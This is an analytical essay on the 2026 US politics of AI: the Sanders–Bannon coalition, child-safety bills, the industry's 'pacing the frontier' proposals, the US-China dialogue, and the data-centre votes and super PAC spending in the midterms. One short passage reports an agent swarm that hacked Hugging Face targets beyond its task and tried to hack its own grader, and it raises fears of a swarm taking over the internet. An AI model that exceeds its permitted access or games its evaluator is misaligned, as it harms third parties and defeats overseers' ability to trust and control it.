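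The principles served the extinction-risk advocates well. They include the October statement's ban, with almost the same conditions. The principle on outside review would let an independent body prohibit some highly autonomous systems before anyone develops them, which is stricter than requiring a licence to release a finished model.

One liability principle addresses the concerns of both halves of the alliance by proposing criminal penalties for executives responsible for prohibited systems aimed at children or for systems that cause catastrophic harm. A legislator could easily pass either penalty without the other.

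Unions got less of what they usually ask for. None of the principles mentions collective bargaining or copyright, even though the declaration was supported by both the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, part of the main American union federation, and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. The AFL-CIO institute published its own supplement with eight further policies, including stronger bargaining rights, protection for intellectual property and a voice for workers in AI research. It also urged people not to accept that AI adoption is inevitable, and stressed that the technology does not supersede workers' knowledge and experience. This last point is hard to reconcile with a campaign based on the fear that machines will soon outdo humans at everything.

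The document also omits bias, China, data centres and federal preemption. These omissions made it easier for Bannon to sign a text that Progressive Democrats of America also supported.

The Future of Life Institute commissioned a poll to show that the public agreed. In *New Poll* (2026), 1,004 likely voters chose between pairs of opposing statements. Eighty per cent preferred humans in charge with strong oversight, and 10 per cent preferred fast, lightly regulated AI. Protecting children from manipulative AI (73 per cent) and prohibiting superintelligence until someone proves it safe (69 per cent) were about equally popular. But hardly anyone chooses "lightly regulated" when the alternative is human control, and these questions didn't measure what voters would give up to get it.

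### Sanders and Bannon at the assembly

On 15 September 2026 the institute brought nearly 300 people to a Washington ballroom for the Pro-Human Assembly. Two parents described what chatbots had told their children before the children killed themselves. The actor Ashley Judd talked about AI's bias against women, which the declaration had left out. The institute's experts talked about automated weapons and superintelligence.

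Accounts differ on how closely Sanders and Bannon worked together. NPR's preview, published by WKNO as *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage to promote* (2026), described them as joining forces, and The Business Times' *Why Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon are agreeing on AI* later described them as appearing together. But according to Wagner and Vigdor's *From Bernie Sanders to Steve Bannon, US political figures sound alarms*, Sanders's spokesperson had told The New York Times in advance that the two would not share a stage.

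At the event, Bannon took the stage directly after Sanders, according to Shepard and Birnbaum (2026) in *AI Fears pair Bernie with Bannon* and a later NPR report on WKAR. AFP's account, published in The Straits Times as *Sanders, Bannon warn of AI dangers in rare left-right alignment*, adds that the two were never on stage together.

There is less evidence that Sanders and Bannon coordinated. Il Foglio's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon join forces against the “tech oligarchs”* (2026) reports that Sanders's spokesperson denied it, but the article also wrongly credits the two men with organising the event, which the institute organised. Still, none of the reports from the event describes joint planning. Bannon did praise Sanders for "a great job of summarizing the risk", and said they had to rise above partisanship.

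Sanders and Bannon agreed about the companies' power but disagreed about who should restrain it. Sanders wanted Congress to pass a law, and announced that he and Greg Casar would put his pause and his ban on superintelligence into a bill. Bannon replied from the same stage, "This is not legislation; this has to be executive action," according to Scripps News' *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon find rare common ground*. He thought a law would be enormously complicated and take too long.

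Bannon was right about the delay, because the House was about to leave Washington until after the November elections. His alternative of presidential action needed only Trump, but the day before, Trump had called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax. A later president could also quickly revoke an executive order, as Trump had done with Biden's order on AI. That route would suit Bannon better than Sanders, because Sanders would have to trust a president whose ignorance about AI he had just called "truly embarrassing".

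Agreeing on solutions was an obstacle, as was the choice between Congress and the president. Curi (2026), in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*, noted that the speakers wanted stronger safeguards but didn't necessarily agree on what they should be. In The Blaze's *When Bernie Sanders and I agree on AI*, a free-market conservative who had helped Glenn Beck write a book said he shared nearly all of Sanders's fears about AI. But he was reluctant to call for new regulations and expected to disagree with Sanders about solutions.

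### The GUARD Act

A bill about one kind of harm should be easier to agree on. In October 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed licensing AI developers in 2023, introduced the GUARD Act. It would ban companies from offering AI companions to minors and require the companions to disclose that they are not human and have no professional credentials. It would also make it a crime for companies to give minors companions that produce sexual content or encourage violence or self-harm. Katie Britt, a Republican co-sponsor from Alabama, said parents had told her "devastating stories" about chatbots that isolated their children and talked to them about suicide.

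The bill covers much the same ground as the declaration's principles on exploiting children, deceptive identity and criminal penalties for executives. For people whose main worry is superintelligence, it offers only a precedent for holding AI companies criminally liable.

The bill drew sponsors from both parties because its subject was narrow, but it did not pass quickly. Eleven months after it was introduced, Garcia was still asking Congress to protect children from AI, and Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, was pointing to private agreements as a way to make progress while Congress did nothing.

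California's experience suggests one reason. On 13 October 2025 Governor Newsom signed SB 243, which requires operators of companion chatbots to remind users that they are talking to a machine and to have procedures for users who talk about suicide. The same day he vetoed AB 1064, which would have kept children from using companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms. He feared it might amount to a ban for minors. Both bills dealt with children and chatbots, but SB 243 was much less restrictive. The GUARD Act is as narrow in subject as either bill, but its remedy is stricter than SB 243's.

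Popularity can also delay a child-safety bill, because party leaders can use it to help pass something less popular. The White House's June offer used the Kids Online Safety Act this way. Garcia rejected that kind of bargain, saying "We don't trade lives" and explaining that parents would not accept a bad AI law to get a good version of the children's bill (Curi, 2026, in *Scoop*). Marsha Blackburn, who was leading the work on the White House trade, spoke at the same assembly as Garcia.

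### Checking ages

Garcia and Blackburn disagreed about what to give up in exchange for child protection, but age verification is a protection that is itself disputed. A company can't exclude minors unless it knows which users are minors, so the GUARD Act would require it to check every user's age, and typing in a date of birth would not be enough. The Electronic Frontier Foundation and other digital rights groups object that adults would have to hand over identity documents or other personal data before talking to a chatbot, and that a company might lose or misuse the data.

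Some child-safety advocates prefer a lighter check, in which the company estimates a user's age. This lets the company collect fewer documents, but it will mistake some minors for adults and some adults for minors. Suppose a service has 900,000 adult users and 100,000 minors, and its estimates are right 95 per cent of the time for each group. The service would let 5,000 minors through and wrongly treat 45,000 adults as children. Those adults would then have to prove their age, probably by submitting documents.

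A third approach is to make the chatbot safe for everyone, so that its maker doesn't need to know who is a child. The declaration leans this way. It doesn't mention age checks, and its principles on addictive design and suicide-risk testing cover all users. This was probably the only position that both Parents RISE! and Meredith Whittaker, whose foundation runs the private messaging app Signal, could endorse. It doesn't satisfy people who think no child should have an AI companion, however well tested.

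### Deals with companies

OpenAI found a partner in the child-safety movement shortly before the New Orleans meeting. Common Sense Media, which advises parents on media and technology, had supported AB 1064 and, after the veto, proposed a measure for California's 2026 ballot. OpenAI proposed a rival measure. In January 2026 they merged the two into one that included age estimation, independent audits and limits on advertising to children.

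The merger freed Common Sense Media from a wealthy opponent with a competing text, and it let OpenAI help write the rules it would have to follow. Many people at New Orleans would have seen a problem with OpenAI's role, because the declaration they were preparing includes a principle against companies having undue influence over the rules that govern them. But a parent who wants protection this year can reasonably prefer a bill the company accepts to a stricter one that the governor vetoes.

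Unions have also made agreements with AI companies. Randi Weingarten's American Federation of Teachers and its New York affiliate reached an agreement with Microsoft that protects students' data from being used to train AI and gives teachers more information about the technology. Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic had already put $23 million into a training academy for teachers that the union announced in July 2025. In October 2025, SAG-AFTRA and OpenAI issued a joint statement on stronger protections after users of OpenAI's video generator, Sora, made unauthorised clips of the actor Bryan Cranston.

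Both unions stayed in the alliance despite these deals. They supported the declaration afterwards or while the deals were in place, and Weingarten praised the Microsoft agreement in the same interview where she promoted the assembly. But the companies hadn't asked for much in return. An agreement on students' data doesn't stop a teachers' union from supporting a ban on superintelligence. The alliance would be under far more strain if a company offered to protect actors' voices on condition that their union stayed out of fights over frontier AI.

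### The charge of a hidden agenda

The institute called the first meeting, organised the assembly and paid for the advertisements. Critics in Silicon Valley and the White House dismiss its work as "AI doomerism" that would slow innovation and help China. That criticism could easily lead to a more specific accusation, that the institute uses grieving parents and worried workers to win support for a halt it has wanted since 2023. This accusation resembles the AI ethics critics' older complaint that talk of extinction is a distraction.

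The institute's chair, the physicist Max Tegmark, answered the charge of hostility to AI by saying that the technology had "incredible opportunities to help humanity flourish". In his account, the declaration offers a better path for AI, and the problem is a few companies that openly want to build something able to replace every human job. Bannon also rejected the charge at the assembly, saying, "We're not doomers." The organisers say the coalition wrote the declaration together over several workshops.

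The accusation of concealment is weak. The ban on superintelligence is the third of the 33 principles, and anyone who looked up the institute would have found the October statement and the 2023 letter. The parents and unions also had their own reasons to join, and they could state their reservations in public, as the AFL-CIO institute's supplement shows.

The institute's influence over the alliance is a more serious problem. It has $8 million for advertising, which bereaved parents seldom have, so it can decide which of the 33 principles voters hear about. Its work in Florida counts in its favour, because counsellor training does not advance its original cause of stopping superintelligence. A federal bill that restricted the most advanced models but overrode state laws on chatbots and children would be a harder test, because the institute would have to choose between that cause and the partners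 who made it popular.

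## The calls to slow frontier AI, summer and autumn 2026

The Future of Life Institute deliberately left the heads of the leading AI companies out of its New Orleans meeting. By September 2026, several of those executives were themselves calling for a slowdown, which they described as "pacing the frontier".

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing frontier AI. The first was that AI had been improving much faster since about the summer because it was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was the behavior of a swarm of OpenAI's agents that broke into Hugging Face in July. The swarm attacked targets unrelated to its task and tried to hack the system that graded it. Nobody was hurt, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over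 the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

Officials had already begun to hold models back. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials found similar capabilities in it. In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, published in August, Siegler (2026) compared the mood to a motor race under a yellow flag, when every driver has to slow down, except that the AI companies had no formal agreement to do so.

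### What each of them would slow

Employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, on 28 July. The Next Web initially reported 1,134 signatories. Willison later counted 1,324, including Amodei, Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development.

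The letter's signatories asked for neither a stop nor a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out, though a typical headline was 6abc's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). Someone who thought the current speed was fine could sign the letter, as long as they wanted there to be a way to slow development.

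Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains why the companies might need such tools. Each company may prefer that they all slow down rather than all race. But a company that slows alone loses ground to the others, so each keeps going. An agreement solves this only if every company can check that the others are keeping it.

Amodei's plan starts with that problem. Each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so they could check how it trains models as well as the finished products. Anthropic committed to this on its own. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, with government help where antitrust law stood in the way. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

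Amodei still thought the pause proposed in 2023 had made little sense. In his view, the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about deception or loss of control, so studying them for that was like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He argued that extra time to study current models would be worthwhile.

Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier development and promised to admit evaluators too. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk wrote "Dario is right", then added that research was unlikely to slow but companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also expressed support, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. In July, Hassabis had proposed a standards body to test frontier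 models across the industry.

The table compares these positions with what pause advocates had demanded in the Statement on Superintelligence and at the Pro-Human Assembly.

| Who | What would slow | Who would decide | For how long | On what condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter, July | Nothing yet; later, automated AI development | The United States with other countries | Not stated | Someone must first develop the tools |
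| Amodei, September | Growth in capabilities, while training continues | Companies and governments, with evaluators checking | Perhaps "an extra year or two" | The United States keeps its lead |
| Altman, September | The frontier, in unspecified ways | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Musk, September | Public release, but not research | Each company | Not stated | Not stated |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Development of superintelligence | Scientists and the public | Until they are satisfied | Broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support |
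| Sanders, September | Advanced AI | Congress, and the American and Chinese presidents by treaty | Until the rules exist; permanently for superintelligence | Scientists establish clear safety rules |

### Where the agreement is verbal

In *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (18 November 2026), Leicht wrote that the consensus was fragile because nobody knew what pacing meant. He took it to mean choosing a speed that institutions can handle, which he compared to flattening the curve in an epidemic. He thought a pause would be a blunder because the country that halted might have to resume from a worse position.

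*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing more strictly, as controlling when AI above a specified capability level is developed in a given jurisdiction. By that definition, Musk's version isn't pacing, because the model already exists inside the company. His version also doesn't address Amodei's main worry, since a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one.

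A hypothetical deal shows how far apart the signatories and the pause advocates are. Suppose American companies agreed to take two years to make progress they could have made in one, while China carried on as before. Amodei could accept this if the United States stayed ahead. The employees would still lack the international effort they asked for, and for pause advocates the deal would only delay the same superintelligence by a year.

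If the United States and China agreed on a verified limit with no end date, pause advocates would get much of what they want, but Amodei would probably object once he thought the safety work had caught up.

Both deals would need ways to see what the laboratories were training, so a programme to develop those methods is the most plausible shared measure. The employees asked for little more than that, which may be why so many people with different views could sign.

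### Trump, Zuckerberg and the charge of self-interest

Trump rejected the slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". According to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, Zuckerberg implied that the industry didn't need one and pointed out that Meta had delayed a model by itself. The delay supports his view that a company can act alone, but Meta was not the leading laboratory, so it is weak evidence of what a leader would do with a rival close behind.

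In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political scientist Dave Karpf (2026) agrees that a commercial race makes harm more likely and that regulation can change companies' incentives. But he objects to the call coming from Anthropic, which was winning the race, preparing to sell shares to the public and describing a potential market of $30 trillion. Karpf doesn't think the industry should police itself, even if Amodei's concern is sincere.

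Amodei's best reply is that he asked governments to make evaluators compulsory for other frontier companies. Another is that the companies have given something up to be cautious. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that OpenAI postponed its own share offering until it could "make confident safety decisions", which would be odd if the warnings were just marketing for investors. But Basu also reports that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion privately at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, so the delay did not cut it off from investors' money.

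Neither reply shows that the companies would accept limits set by someone else, but both make it harder to dismiss the technical proposal on the basis of who made it. An evaluator with real access could expose Anthropic's failures whatever Amodei's motives were.

The word "pacing" even appealed to some people who want AI to advance quickly. In *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, Rao (2026) summarized his argument as "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". Accelerationists who accept this argument want pacing because they expect it to bring advanced AI sooner, which pause advocates would consider a reason to oppose it.

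### An agreement with Beijing

On 23 September, Altman and Amodei briefed the UN Security Council, where a White House adviser had rejected global governance of AI a year earlier. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports that Altman repeated his message that people must stay in control.

Two days later, after Trump and Xi met in Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *US, China agree on AI incident channel* (2026) reports that the White House expected the next high-level exchange on AI's risks and benefits by November.

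Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the plans on 10 November, before another meeting between the two presidents in Shenzhen. In The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he says the governments expect to exchange methods for testing models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He also warns against "illusions" about their differences. Neither the channel nor the exchange would limit how fast either country builds AI.

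Security hawks can easily tolerate this dialogue because a warning about an accident need not reduce the US lead, whereas a limit on training might. Amodei wants to cooperate with China on safety while denying it advanced chips and chipmaking equipment and stopping the theft and unauthorised distillation of American models. To Beijing, that could look like being asked to stay behind. Alberto recounts that China called his proposal a "Cold War playbook" and that the state-run Global Times saw it as an attempt to exclude China from global AI governance.

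Pause advocates need China's agreement more than the hawks do, because a halt that binds only American companies would leave Chinese ones free to continue. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has drafted a treaty that would bind both countries. The treaty's supporters see an incident channel as at most a first contact between officials who might later negotiate limits.

Populists are divided, and Bannon's quarantine could block the treaty Sanders wants. Verifying a limit would probably require American and Chinese experts to share some information about their countries' computing and how to inspect it.

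Some analysts think the United States could slow down without waiting for China. Lifland and colleagues argue that weaker American models would give Chinese companies less to distil or steal. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow American work closely. It concludes that limiting American companies' computing power or their use of automated research would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it.

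Those figures leave little room for Amodei's "extra year or two". If the United States lost a year while China kept its current speed, the US lead of six or seven months would disappear. If Chinese progress slowed to the rate ChinaTalk expects without American work to copy, the United States might just keep its lead through a one-year delay, but it would not through a two-year delay. This comparison is rough because nobody has observed how fast China would progress alone.

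### The White House accord of 29 September

Six executives, from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. Jeff Bezos and the heads of Microsoft and AMD attended without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

The companies agreed to four layers of oversight:

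- Internal controls would monitor each model's abilities and stop it from hacking other systems.
- An internal team would check that the controls worked and that the company fixed any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator would make its own assessment.
- An independent committee of the board would receive the reports and oversee the repairs.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it doesn't create a common auditor or set a testing method. Companies can therefore choose their own auditors, which AI Now had warned against in 2023. The outside auditor is a step towards Amodei's first proposal, though the accord doesn't promise the auditor the same access as an employee. It doesn't limit the speed of development or include an international effort, so the signatories of the employees' letter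 got almost none of what they asked for.

The accord required no company to slow down, so both supporters and opponents of a slowdown could sign it. Zuckerberg called it "a significant positive step", while Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, which Basu took to mean that Sacks considered the job done. The accord does not rule out turning the commitments into law.

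On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" where the law allowed. The government now uses almost the same word for existing AI systems as Sanders uses for the technology he wants to ban, so a future promise of "safe super intelligence" could refer to either.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI proposed in November

Amodei and the leaders of OpenAI each published new proposals on 30 November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" but asked Congress to legislate for risk assessments, tests and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and measures to pace the frontier.

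Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successor. People could study the model in the meantime, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Public agencies or licensed outside bodies would also test models and could block their training or deployment, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. This brings Amodei close to the licensing Altman proposed in 2023.

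Anthropic had already adopted a 14-day wait, with an exception for safety work, and delayed the start of its next model's training by at least six weeks, from November to January. It also paused new frontier releases until it could detect misuse better. Amodei called the training delay "very substantial" because American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart.

It would still take almost nine delays of six weeks to make up a year. Waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to a year after four to six generations of models, but only if companies could make no progress while they waited. Since other research could continue, the law would probably delay progress by less than these totals.

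Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a different kind of limit. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits, which would change over time, on how far superintelligence exceeds people. Even a system that does what people intend could be beyond their control if they can't understand it. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. The first threshold would focus on whether people can monitor the models.

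OpenAI wants to measure capability partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A model that always gave the correct next word a one-in-ten chance would have a perplexity of 10, and a better model would score lower. But Diario TI reports that Pachocki admitted the measure is hard to compare between laboratories and misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't check OpenAI's figures, because they come from its internal code.

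Amodei welcomed the measure as a step towards a common yardstick. His proposal differs from Altman and Brockman's mainly in who would have authority. He wants the law to decide, while they describe standards shared by developers and give governments no specific role.

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video start-up Argil, responded to Amodei's proposal with the old complaint about regulatory capture. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that he also asked who would control the officials able to shut AI down. Amodei's plan doesn't answer that question, but it partly addresses the fear that companies would use regulation to escape responsibility, because he opposes weakening their liability and wants states to remain free to pass stronger safety laws in most areas.

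The newsletter writer Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports much of the plan but doubts that the companies will carry it out in full. He thinks a company could satisfy a legal duty to assess risks with a carefully written report that reveals little. Amodei rejects a pause because he worries that authoritarian states would get ahead. Zvi points out that this objection wouldn't apply to a pause that included everyone, and he wants Amodei to say whether he would support one. Amodei promises to stop if he comes to believe that AI can't be built safely, but Zvi sees no explanation of how he would find out in time.

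By December, some evidence supported these doubts. Zvi reported that the laboratories had let evaluators in but were not giving them full employee-like access, partly to protect trade secrets. Freedom Bunker reported that Google, whose AI chief had endorsed Amodei's call in September, had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October.

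## Data centres and the November 2026 elections

On 3 November 2026, about 40 communities in ten US states voted on local ballot measures about whether to allow AI data centres, and nearly all of them voted against the industry. On the same day, Democrats won both houses of Congress in an election on which rival AI groups had spent tens of millions of dollars.

### Why left and right both object

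A voter can oppose a data centre without having any opinion about superintelligence. Data centres use a lot of electricity and often a lot of water, and a utility that builds power lines or plants to supply one may spread the cost across all its customers. In *Midterm rout for data centers* (Mother Jones, 2026), Jamil Davis, who organises Black voters in northern Florida, says people bring up utility bills and data centres almost every time he knocks on doors. The article traces much of the national opposition to Memphis, where Black-led groups challenged pollution from Elon Musk's xAI site and demanded more public oversight. Betz's *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Fox Business, 2026) describes much the same complaint in conservative language, as worries about electricity costs and local control.

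Many people also distrust the companies and doubt their promises. Ron DeSantis, Florida's Republican governor, thinks the claims about jobs and lower property taxes are largely overblown, according to Michigan Public's *These major issues have brought together Democrats and Republicans in states* (2026). By February, Democrats in New York and Maine and Republicans in Oklahoma had proposed temporary bans on data centres. Each group was legislating for its own state, so they didn't have to agree on a joint text.

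An Annenberg survey of 1,320 people in June and July, cited by Gage, found that 61 per cent of voters opposed a data centre near their home and 14 per cent supported one. Random error for a sample that size is about three points either way. Gage adds that three quarters of Democrats and nearly two thirds of Republicans oppose a nearby facility. In other polls, 55 per cent of Ohio adults (FOX 2 Detroit, *How data centers lost in the midterm elections*, 2026) and 75 per cent of the public (The New Republic, *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban*, 2026) were opposed.

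Data centres divide people who agree about other AI issues. Among unions, the building trades want the construction jobs, and the AFL-CIO has not got its members to agree on a position. Gage reports that even some left-wing populists think it is a mistake to tie the fight over data centres to AI regulation.

Catastrophic-risk reformers have another reason to doubt that data centres are the right target. A local ban doesn't require anyone to test a model, and a company can build somewhere else, possibly in a country where American safety rules are harder to enforce. Pause advocates might still welcome the delay, but only if enough places refuse to host data centres.

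Libertarians accept part of the campaign against data centres. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) supports letting communities decide for themselves, even if they say no, but objects to Bernie Sanders's call for a national ban because Washington would be interfering in local land use. A conservative who voted against a data centre in her town could easily agree with both points.

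### The local votes

By one count, 40 of 41 ballot measures went against the data centre industry. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people, where voters rejected extra reviews for some industrial projects. FOX 2 Detroit cites a count of 44 to 1, and Ballotpedia's wider list for 2026 has 46 of 47, according to *Election results 2026* (Chen, 2026). The measures ranged from zoning rules to outright bans. One in Kansas imposed a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can reverse it.

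Mother Jones reports that 77 per cent of voters rejected data centre development. If 55 per cent of the voters in these places were Democrats and all of them voted for restrictions, about half of the other voters would also have had to do so to reach 77 per cent. The support must have crossed party lines, and because a ballot measure has no party label, this is the clearest evidence of left-right agreement from the election.

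The votes are weaker evidence about the country as a whole. Twenty-one of the successful measures were in Ohio, and citizens rather than officials started more than half of the initiatives, so the votes mostly took place where opponents had already organised.

The effect on construction is also uncertain. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* reports that more than 300 local bans had delayed only three projects, totalling 2.3 gigawatts, while companies expected to bring 38 gigawatts online by 2027. But Data Center Watch, which Gage cites, counted 75 projects worth $130 billion that opponents blocked or delayed in the first quarter of 2026. The two counts may measure different things, since residents can also stop a project without a ban, through a lawsuit or a planning decision.

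To address complaints about electricity bills, Trump got technology companies, governors and utilities to sign a pledge that data centres would pay for their own power. If the pledge works, people who worry only about their bills could stop opposing data centres, but it would not address neighbours' objections to noise or pollution.

### Who paid for the campaigns

Most of the AI money went through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future wants light federal regulation that overrides state laws, while Public First wants stricter safeguards. Two smaller populist committees, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, mainly campaigned against candidates they considered too close to the industry.

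| Network | Main funders or leaders | Spending | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each); OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna ($25 million together) | At least $54 million | 41 of 48 candidates elected, many in safe seats |
| Public First | Anthropic ($20 million by June, $40 million by November); Dario Amodei ($1 million) and other AI company staff | More than $63 million, by its own count | 10 of 17 candidates elected |
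| Guardrails Alliance | AI company employees and two teachers' and professors' unions | More than $1 million in each of two races | All five general-election targets lost |
| Tomorrow Together | Led by Rob Flaherty, who worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign, and Karthik Ganapathy | No total reported | All six targets lost |

The totals and records for the two large networks come from a Bloomberg report, republished by NDTV Profit as *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Federal Election Commission (FEC) data support only part of them. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026), which uses FEC data, shows that Public First's Democratic arm had spent $18.49 million for or against candidates by 1 December. Its Republican arm had spent $7.88 million, according to Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026). Together they spent $26.4 million, well short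 of the reported $63 million. Some of the difference went to allies, including $3 million for a committee supporting Scott Wiener, the author of SB 1047 and SB 53, who won a seat in Congress.

Much of Public First's money is also hard to trace. Public First Action, the network's nonprofit, said in June that it had raised $80 million (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). Anthropic had contributed $20 million by then, and as of Gage's September edition the nonprofit had disclosed no other donor.

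Gage's post-election total of $27.9 million for the industry's side looks too low. Leading the Future's Democratic arm alone spent $18.79 million, according to Transformer's *Think Big* (2026), and a newer affiliate spent another $2.51 million on one Senate race. Citation Needed had recorded $9.3 million in support of Republicans by July. These sums total $30.6 million, excluding most of the network's later spending on Republicans.

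### Alex Bores's defeat in New York

The most expensive fight between the networks was a Democratic primary in June. Alex Bores, a state assemblyman who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act, was running for Congress in Manhattan. According to FEC data, Leading the Future spent $8.16 million against him and Public First spent $15.03 million for him. Three other committees that favoured AI safeguards, including Guardrails Alliance, brought the total on his side to $21.3 million, 2.6 times what Leading the Future spent. Bores lost to Micah Lasher by 39 per cent to 35.

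Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, describe Bores as "buried by Big Tech's coffers", which leaves out how much his own side spent. But the ratio of 2.6 to 1 in favour of Bores's side excludes about $10 million that Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, put into a committee for Lasher, his former aide. Bloomberg did not give AI as a reason. With that money included, Bores's side outspent the other by only about 17 per cent.

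*AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Lasher also campaigned on AI safety, so voters weren't choosing between regulation and no regulation. The result better illustrates how little a large advertising budget can guarantee.

The victory also lost Leading the Future some of its donors' support. OpenAI employees objected so strongly after the race that Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million to the network. In October the investor Ron Conway, its only named Democratic donor, distanced himself from it.

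### Money, issue and wave

Both networks had largely stopped spending on close races by the autumn. An Intercept analysis, summarised in HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026), found just before the election that only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. November was therefore a poor test of what their money could do. Democrats also flipped more than 40 House seats, which made it a bad year for anyone supporting Republicans.

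Leading the Future's largest general-election loss was in South Carolina, where its affiliates spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican senator Darline Graham. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won a state that Trump had carried by 18 points. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown called his opponent, Jon Husted, "the face of data centers" and beat him by about five points. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) concludes that anger over data centres helped Democrats win.

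Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thinks AI decided few votes outside the local measures and some local races. In an NBC exit poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor. But Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*, point out that more people gave that answer about corruption, the cost of living and the Iran war. Voters could choose several factors, so the poll doesn't show how many would have voted differently if the candidates had agreed about AI. I find Hashim's reading more convincing for Congress, because Democrats also won in places where data centres were not a prominent issue.

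The populists' perfect record should also be interpreted with care. Gage counts 11 defeats out of 11, but Husted is on both committees' lists, so only ten people lost. Nine were Republicans. If each of them had a 90 per cent chance of losing in such a year without the committees' spending, there was about a 39 per cent chance that all nine would lose. That chance would be higher if a national swing moved the races together.

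The tenth was Jimmy Gomez, a Los Angeles Democrat, so the Democratic wave can't explain his defeat. Guardrails Alliance spent more than $1 million against him and $300,000 for the winner, Angela Gonzalez-Torres, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*. His loss is the best single piece of evidence that the committee's money mattered, although local causes could also explain it.

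### Public First's Republicans

Public First supports candidates from both parties because it doesn't want AI safety to become a partisan issue. Most of the Democrats it supported won in November. Of the Republicans on Gage's list, four House candidates lost and Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska won. In Florida's 25th district, Scott Singer, a Republican supported by Public First, lost to Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat whom Leading the Future had supported in the primary. Party evidently mattered more in that race than which side of the AI dispute had supported the candidate.

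The network had spent heavily on Republicans. Excluding the money for Bores, its Democratic arm spent $3.46 million directly on candidates, less than half of what the Republican arm spent. The Democratic arm also spent some of its money opposing a Republican, Gabe Evans of Colorado, which may have made his colleagues less convinced by the network's offer of friendship.

The losses don't show that voters punished Republicans for favouring AI rules, since Republicans who opposed such rules also lost. A donor could still conclude that supporting Democrats alone is a better use of money, but Public First needs Republican votes in the Senate.

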